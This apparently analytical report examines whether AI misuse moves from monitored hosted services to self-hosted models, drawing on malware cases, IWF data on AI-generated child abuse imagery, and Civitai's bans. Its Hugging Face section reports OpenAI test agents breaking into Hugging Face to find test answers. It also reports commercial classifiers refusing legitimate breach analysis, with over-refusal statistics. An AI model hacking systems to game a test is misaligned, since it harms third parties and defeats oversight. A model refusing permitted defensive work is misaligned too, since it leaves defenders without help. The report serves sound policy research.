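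Even a company with a good team may need outside help to find a case. In 2024, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that were producing articles and social media posts against Ukraine and the West. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024), it started looking after reading clues in a threat report from Meta. OpenAI could then search its own accounts and records. If the operation had run its model on a private server, the same clues would have led to the social media accounts but not to a log of prompts.

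Counting cases is also unreliable because news outlets repeat the same finding. A search for criminal AI services returns many articles about Xanthorox that all go back to Google, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Cases also differ enormously in size, so a count might give a failed software project the same weight as a criminal service with hundreds of customers.

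Some apparent cases aren't crimes. Researchers at New York University wrote a program that used OpenAI's gpt-oss through Ollama as an experiment, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. The Slovak security company ESET found it there and named it PromptLock. In August 2025, ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files for money. It seemed to be the clearest example yet of criminals using a self-hosted model until the researchers explained that it was theirs.

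PromptLock shows that malware can work with a self-hosted model, but it is not evidence that any criminal has used one that way. Anyone who counted it as a self-hosted attack in the first few days would have been wrong, because no attack took place. The call to Ollama also leaves some doubt about where the model runs, because Ollama can run on the infected computer, on a server the attacker rents, or on a stranger's exposed server.

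A better method would start from evidence that doesn't depend on hosts. Malware is the most promising source, because security companies collect it from victims and any program that calls a model must contain a way to reach it. Researchers could count how many of the programs found in a year call a commercial API, a third-party host or a private server. So far there are very few to count. LameHug called a hosted open-weight model, PromptLock was an experiment, and Google's February 2026 research describes HONESTCUE, a malware family with experimental calls to Gemini. The method would also miss attackers who use a model to write their malware beforehand, since the finished program may not contain any trace of the model.

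Investigators could study criminal chatbots in a similar way. They could buy access to a random selection of the services on sale, including those that claim to be self-hosted, and test each one as Simonovich did. Where the model's answers weren't enough, they could send the service a few unusual but harmless sentences and ask the big hosts to search for them. A match would show which host was running the model. If no host found them, the service might be using its own hardware, a host that keeps no text, or a host that didn't take part.

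## Sexual content and the move from moderated services to local models

Published cases of hacking and propaganda are too few and too unevenly reported to show whether people who misuse models prefer to run them on their own machines. Sexual content offers better evidence because most hosted services ban at least some of it, image models run on ordinary computers, and many of the people involved discuss their tools on public forums. If rules and monitoring push people towards self-hosting anywhere, they should do so here.

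### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 with OpenAI's technology and got early access to a more powerful version the following summer (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). That version was GPT-3, a closed model, so the stories went through OpenAI as well as Latitude. OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day, according to the copy of Simonite's article in the AI Incident Database.

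In February 2021, Latitude's founder told Utah Business that the company did not intend to police players' stories. By April it was doing so, because OpenAI had changed its rules to prohibit text depicting the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude agreed with the change, according to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, but had very little time to build its own filter. The alternative was OpenAI's filter, which also blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence. Latitude's rushed filter flagged some innocent stories, and moderators could read what it flagged.

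Players objected both to the errors and to having their stories read. A researcher quoted by Vice estimated that almost half of the players had sexual stories, while Latitude declined to give a figure. In May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon later explained that OpenAI had traced them to a contractor at a firm used by OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. Text that players considered private had therefore reached Latitude, OpenAI and two other companies.

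Some players left for NovelAI and HoloAI, two rival hosted services. Others chose KoboldAI, an open-source program for running open models, either on their own computers or on Colab, Google's service for running code on its machines. Some people believed that most players had left, but nobody seems to have counted them, so it is unclear whether more moved to other hosts or to local models. The episode also provides little evidence about illegal content, since many complaints came from people whose stories were lawful.

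Latitude then announced in August 2021 that requests triggering OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which quotes the announcement. A player could continue the same story in the same app, perhaps without noticing the switch. Anyone looking only at GPT-3's output would have seen sexual stories decline, even though the players were still using the app.

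### What the Internet Watch Foundation can see

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. Its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) studied one dark web forum for one month. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* covers 2025, and Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the newest figures.

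| Period | Material | AI-generated items judged criminal |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 11,108 images, selected from 20,254 on one forum | 2,978 images |
| 2025 | 491 reports, from the public and from analysts' own searches | 8,111 images and videos |
| January to June 2026 | Still images only | 6,310 images |

These figures don't form a trend, because the IWF gathered them in different ways. In 2023, analysts assessed only the images most likely to be criminal, so the 27% they found to be criminal is not a rate for AI images in general. The 2025 total depends partly on where analysts searched and what the public reported. None of the figures shows where the models ran.

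The IWF bases its view on that question largely on what offenders write to each other. In 2023 its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, said "we believe" that people were making the material with open-source software on their own computers, according to CARE (2023), a Christian charity. Sexton told reporters that closed services such as OpenAI's DALL-E seemed better at blocking misuse. Fortune (2023) named Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, as a tool that offenders favoured. The software took up only a couple of gigabytes, and once people had downloaded it they could generate images offline, with what the IWF called "no opportunity for detection".

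IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders and reports that some dark web forums ban members who use cloud-based models to make child sexual abuse material. Forum members often mention surveillance, data retention and the risk that a company could link the activity to a person. This is much better evidence of motive than exists for CopyCop. The bans also suggest that some members had been using cloud services, since there would otherwise have been little need for them.

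Offenders also exchange model files, and analysts found 202 specialised models on one forum in December 2025. The files are of little use to people who don't control the machine that runs them.

The timing of AI-generated videos also suggests that offenders use open models. The IWF recorded 13 criminal AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, when several open video models came out. Commercial services could already generate video in 2024, so the rise should have started earlier if offenders had relied on them. The IWF treats the new models as a possible cause, but it does not record which model made each video, and changes in where analysts looked may explain part of the increase.

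All this evidence comes disproportionately from careful people. Someone who generates illegal images on a mainstream service and keeps them private will not appear on a dark web forum, and only the host might notice. Evidence from these forums therefore probably overstates the share of misuse that is self-hosted. Published cases of state-linked misuse probably have the opposite bias. The IWF also misses a lot of local use, because it cannot investigate peer-to-peer networks or see models stored on offline devices.

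Some illegal material comes from hosted services. In 2025, IWF analysts found that some companion sites, which offer conversations with AI characters, also generated criminal images. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Customers don't need hardware or technical skill. The operator may be able to read everything, but has an obvious reason not to report it.

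### Civitai's new rules and the copies that followed

Civitai is a website where people share image models, many of them modified versions of open-weight ones. Visitors can download the models or generate images on the site. The technology news site 404 Media found that Civitai's generator sent prompts to the company OctoML, which produced the images on AWS machines. OctoML's executives said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". This is a rare published case of a host recognising misuse of the models it ran. If the users had downloaded the models and run them on their own computers, neither Civitai nor OctoML would have received the prompts or been able to notice the abuse.

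Civitai can still check the models that people upload. According to company figures cited in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month.

In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, made models of real people harder to find, and stopped users from earning money from them. It acted under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Card payments still stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai also banned models of real people altogether. The company partly attributed this ban to new American and European laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

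The ban affected a large part of the site. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 (15%) were add-ons designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and by July more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose.

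So about one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared where a journalist could find them. The share that survived must be higher, because people who had already downloaded a model could keep it or share it privately. Other Civitai users took their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, Tensor.Art announced its own restrictions, also under pressure from payment companies.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) is the widest measurement. It found 23,947 image models on eight model-sharing sites that were advertised for purposes at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. This broad definition includes models that copy cartoon characters as well as models for abuse.

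Civitai's April rules took effect on the 23rd. Of the models in the study newly listed that month, 62% were on an archive site with no published content policy, and 79% of those had come from Civitai on the 24th. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration.

This may be better described as copying than as a move. Every model the researchers found on the archive site came from somewhere else, and the site mostly links to files stored on other services. The large number of entries from one site on a single day looks more like an automated import than like many people each deciding to leave. A few people also seem to do much of the archiving, since 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 archived files that the researchers traced to Hugging Face. Developers also kept using Civitai, where new uploads of these models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

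The copies made Civitai's rules less effective. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the models remained available after their original sites banned them, though they give this as a share of the archive's models in one place (about 1,000 models) and of all the models in another (about 2,900).

These studies followed files. None of them shows how many people stopped generating images on Civitai and started doing so at home.

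Some evidence suggests that stricter rules encourage local use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that when Civitai tightened its policy in 2023, one user wrote that they would have to download models in case the site later removed them, and so generate more of their images offline. Civitai could find out how common this response was, because it gave uploaders short notice before deleting models of real people in 2025. It could compare downloads of those models during the notice period with downloads of models it planned to keep. A rise only in downloads of the models due for removal would show that people were saving copies before the deletion. Civitai could then check whether the accounts that downloaded them went on to generate fewer images on the site.

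### Is the movement systematic?

For people who make child sexual abuse material and gather on dark web forums, all four premises behind the move to self-hosting seem to hold. Mainstream hosts look for the material, forum members know and fear this, and an ordinary computer can run the models. Hosted alternatives exist, but these communities reject them because they consider them traceable. It is reasonable to call their preference for local models systematic.

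Many people who use local models for sexual content may never have moved from a monitored service. Someone who began with Stable Diffusion on a home computer did not leave one, even if fear of monitoring influenced the choice. This distinction doesn't change estimates of how much abuse hosts can see, because local use is invisible to them either way. But it does limit what a new rule can achieve, because a host that tightens its filter cannot drive out people who were never its customers, and it has no old logs of theirs to search.

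Much lawful sexual content, by contrast, seems to stay on hosted services that allow it. Roleplay, a category that in some versions includes adult content, makes up between a quarter and a half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, though nobody has published how much of that is sexual. Wang and colleagues also found two companies that offered 3,930 of the models in their study through hosted APIs. Someone whose preferred service bans a lawful story or image can often find another host that allows it.

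Low hardware costs therefore can't explain the difference. People who enjoy adult roleplay can run a small model on a gaming PC just as offenders can, yet many still pay a host, presumably because it is easier and they have little to fear from its logs. Offenders risk prison, which gives them a strong reason to run models locally.

The law also limits the supply of lenient hosts. A company can openly sell adult roleplay if it can find a payment processor, but anyone selling child abuse material has to do it secretly and risks arrest. Models of real people have fallen between these two cases because some uses are legal and others are not. That may be why so many of the models Civitai banned turned up on other public sites.

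Changes in the law could also make local use riskier. The Free Press Journal reports that the UK has made it illegal to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model. Police who seize a computer can then investigate the model as well as any images, but they still need a reason to seize the computer. The IWF notes that the EU has no uniform ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

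### Would fraud, cyberattacks or weapons research follow?

The same pattern would appear with another harm only if hosts could recognise that harm, people feared the consequences, a model they could afford to run was good enough, and they had no easier way to avoid being identified.

Fraud easily meets the hardware condition, because a small model can write a persuasive email. But while a host can recognise an abusive image by its content, it may not be able to tell a fake bank message from a real one. The fraudster also has to contact victims and collect their money, and either step may be more likely than a prompt to lead to an arrest. Stolen accounts are also for sale, so most fraudsters have little reason to self-host. This could change quickly if hosts became much better at recognising fraud, because the hardware is so cheap.

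For cyberattacks, the answer probably depends on the task. Hosts can recognise some malicious requests, but many resemble the work of an IT department or a company testing its own security, as LameHug's did. A small model may be enough for simple tasks, but a long attack on a well-defended network may need one of the largest models, which costs far more to run privately than through a host.

The quality gap may also matter more for hacking. The IWF reports an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial ones. An offender who uses an older image model gets a less realistic picture, but an attacker who uses an older coding model may fail to break into the network. Researchers could search hacking and fraud forums for rules against cloud models, similar to the rules the IWF found. The trade in stolen keys for commercial services suggests that such rules are far from universal.

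Research on biological or chemical weapons is closer to child abuse material in that major hosts prohibit it and anyone planning an attack has every reason to fear being reported. But people who make illegal images can reuse tools and models that a large community of hobbyists built for lawful purposes, and their product is finished once the computer has generated it. A weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so a supplier or colleague may notice something even if no host ever receives a prompt. Evidence about images can't show whether a model run at home would help enough with a weapon to be worth using.

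## Hugging Face's breach response: legitimate work that moves to self-hosting

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face moved its investigation from hosted models to its own machines because commercial models had refused much of the work of analysing the attack. People who make illegal images, by contrast, run models locally because they fear a host's logs.

### What Hugging Face ran, and where

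The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face didn't know this when it began to investigate. It had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done, which credentials the intruder had reached and which actions were decoys.

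Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company gave this job to its own AI agents. The agents first used leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on its own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

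The disclosure did not name the models that refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the timeline, published on 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The timeline also said that they refused "a large part" of the work, so they must have accepted some requests. The disclosure refers to "providers", but both named models come from one company. The case is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's safeguards in July 2026 and weaker evidence about American models in general.

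Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story, because its business depends on people using open models. But other companies' statements support the main points. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. Anthropic had said before the attack that its safeguards would block some harmless requests.

### Why the safeguards blocked the victim

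Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests that seem to ask for help with hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. The company made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The attack on Hugging Face began eight days later.

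When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. This may be why Hugging Face named both Fable and Opus, though it could also have tried them separately. Either way, Opus didn't solve the problem.

Hugging Face could have explained that it was the victim, but an attacker could have made the same claim. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models into treating their requests as defensive work. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the real limit was the provider's lack of an immediate way to verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for proving where data comes from, so it has a solution to promote, but its diagnosis fits the facts.

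*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in older models. It analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure.

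Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the user's role as a defender, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but that figure is much less reliable because, judging by the published rates, it rests on only about ten prompts.

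The study is also limited because its models date from 2024 and it counted vague or unhelpful answers as refusals. It found no refusals for log analysis, the task that Hugging Face was doing, but Hugging Face's logs were full of attack code and the students' logs may not have been. The sample included no prompts from real attackers, so the study can't show how many attacks the same safeguards would have stopped.

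One of the study's three models, the open-weight Llama 3.3, refused 6.6% of the prompts. Running a model privately removes the host's classifiers but not the refusals its developer trained into it. GLM-5.2 may have needed no changes for Hugging Face's purposes. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits in tests by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

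### Sensitive work and harmful work

Hugging Face's switch meets the definition of displacement because the company left a monitored service over its rules. But the company's work was sensitive rather than harmful, since it involved dangerous material and confidential data but was meant to stop an attack. People who argue that risky use moves to self-hosting often treat sensitive and harmful work as the same, because the same filters affect both.

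Defensive work and an attack can look the same in a host's records. Anthropic would have seen an account submit attack code, run into repeated blocks and then stop. An attacker who gave up on Claude and downloaded a model would leave much the same record. Even with a full log from Hugging Face's own server, an outsider might not be able to tell the two apart, because a classifier that looks for attack code would find it throughout.

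The agents that broke in used closed models running on OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. Hugging Face used the self-hosted open-weight model to respond to the breach, but an attacker could have used the same model. One unusual case can't show which arrangement is generally more dangerous. NIST reports that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

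The requests a filter drives away from a host can be mostly legitimate and still be much riskier than average. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 requests a host receives contain attack code, 900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. A filter that can't distinguish the two groups blocks 80% of each, and everyone it blocks moves to a private server. The host loses 800 requests, of which 720 are legitimate and 80 are harmful. Counting all 800 as harmful would overstate the harmful use that moved by a factor of ten. Yet 10% of the requests that moved are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the host's original traffic.

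If providers approved most defenders before an emergency, fewer defenders would have to move to self-hosting, and the people who still moved after a refusal would be more likely to be attackers. By 21 July, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models for security work. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic's similar programme covers Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and that security teams still get refusals from the models that are supposed to be less strict. PromptArmor sells software that monitors the AI in companies' suppliers, so it benefits from worry about those suppliers.

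A blocked defender doesn't have to self-host. CNA reports that GLM-5.2 had risen quickly in OpenRouter's usage rankings, so a small company without suitable hardware could probably have sent its logs to a third-party host. The work would then stay on a hosted service, but the company would be giving logs full of its passwords to a host it might not know.

### Other lawful reasons to self-host

Hugging Face called keeping the data in-house a "second benefit" of using GLM-5.2. It can't have been the reason for the switch, because the company had first sent attack material to outside providers. For other organisations, confidentiality alone is enough reason to self-host. PromptArmor notes that customers can use Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic store their interactions and have people review them. A bank investigating a breach might find that unacceptable even if the model never refused a request.

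The law or a contract may also limit where data can go. A hospital may have to keep patient records in its own country, or a supplier may have promised a customer not to pass designs to anyone else. Self-hosting doesn't automatically satisfy such rules, since a rented server can be abroad, but it lets the organisation choose the location. OpenMined imagines a recruitment company in Europe that processes confidential job applications with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, then passes some of the assessment work to an American model through an API. The American company's logs would record only the less private part of the work.

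A firm that sorts thousands of invoices every night might save money by buying a graphics card, given how quickly Knoop and Holtmann found that one pays for itself under heavy use, but a firm with a few hundred questions a week would not. Some places, such as ships at sea, have no reliable connection to a host, and some factories deliberately keep their control systems off the internet. Small local models suit many of these jobs.

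Organisations may also want a model that nobody else can switch off. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fable 5 would have been unavailable to Hugging Face if the agents had attacked three weeks earlier.

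After the breach, Hugging Face advised security teams to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise tells teams to plan for refusals when they choose tools for investigating attacks. If many companies follow this advice, there will be more private copies of powerful models kept for emergencies. Downloads would then be an especially poor guide to use, because such a model might process almost nothing for years and then millions of tokens in a weekend.

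### What surveys of organisations count

Surveys could show how common lawful self-hosting is, but those that count how many models a company uses don't answer the question. OpenMined cites two:

| Survey | Who ran it and what they sell | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chief information officers, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, including OpenRouter | 37% used five or more models |
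| Enterprises | The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with Google Cloud, which sells hosted models and rents out machines | An average of 2.6 models |

A company that uses five models through Amazon's Bedrock would look more adventurous in both surveys than one that runs only Llama on its own servers, although only the second company self-hosts. Asking whether a company uses open-weight models wouldn't show whether it self-hosts either, because it might get them from a host.

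A more useful survey would ask whether the organisation runs an open-weight model on machines it controls, how much of its total use goes through that model, and why. The share of use matters because a company can self-host a model but rarely use it. If 60 out of 100 equally sized companies self-host a model but each uses it for only 5% of its tokens, self-hosting accounts for 3% of the group's total use. Answers about motives would need careful interpretation, since a company may be more willing to say that it self-hosts for privacy than to admit that a provider closed its account. A survey of companies would also leave out the people on dark web forums.

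### Size and risk

Ordinary private work can make the unseen part of a model's use much larger without making it more dangerous. The table continues the filter example. In the last row, companies also start running 79,200 harmless requests on their own servers, such as requests to summarize confidential contracts that they would never have sent to a host.

| Stage | Hosted requests | Harmful | Self-hosted requests | Harmful | Visible share |
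|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| After the filter | 99,200 | 20 | 800 | 80 | 99.2% |
| With the contract work added | 99,200 | 20 | 80,000 | 80 | 55.4% |

The contract work makes the self-hosted part 100 times as large and cuts the share the host can see from 99.2% to 55.4%. But the number of harmful requests stays at 80, and the host still sees one harmful request in five, so a regulator would be wrong to take the fall as a sign of growing danger.

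If 800 of the 80,000 self-hosted requests were harmful instead of 80, the visible share would still be 55.4%, but ten times as many harmful requests would go unseen. Evidence that most people self-host for good reasons would lower the estimated rate of harm among self-hosted requests, but it wouldn't limit the damage that the remaining few could do.

Providers could help measure the lawful part with records they already hold. When a company joins a trusted access programme, the provider could check whether it had blocked that company's requests before. Counting these cases across all the companies it approved would give a minimum number of legitimate customers its filter had turned away. The provider could also ask those customers what they used instead and whether they have since returned to the hosted model.
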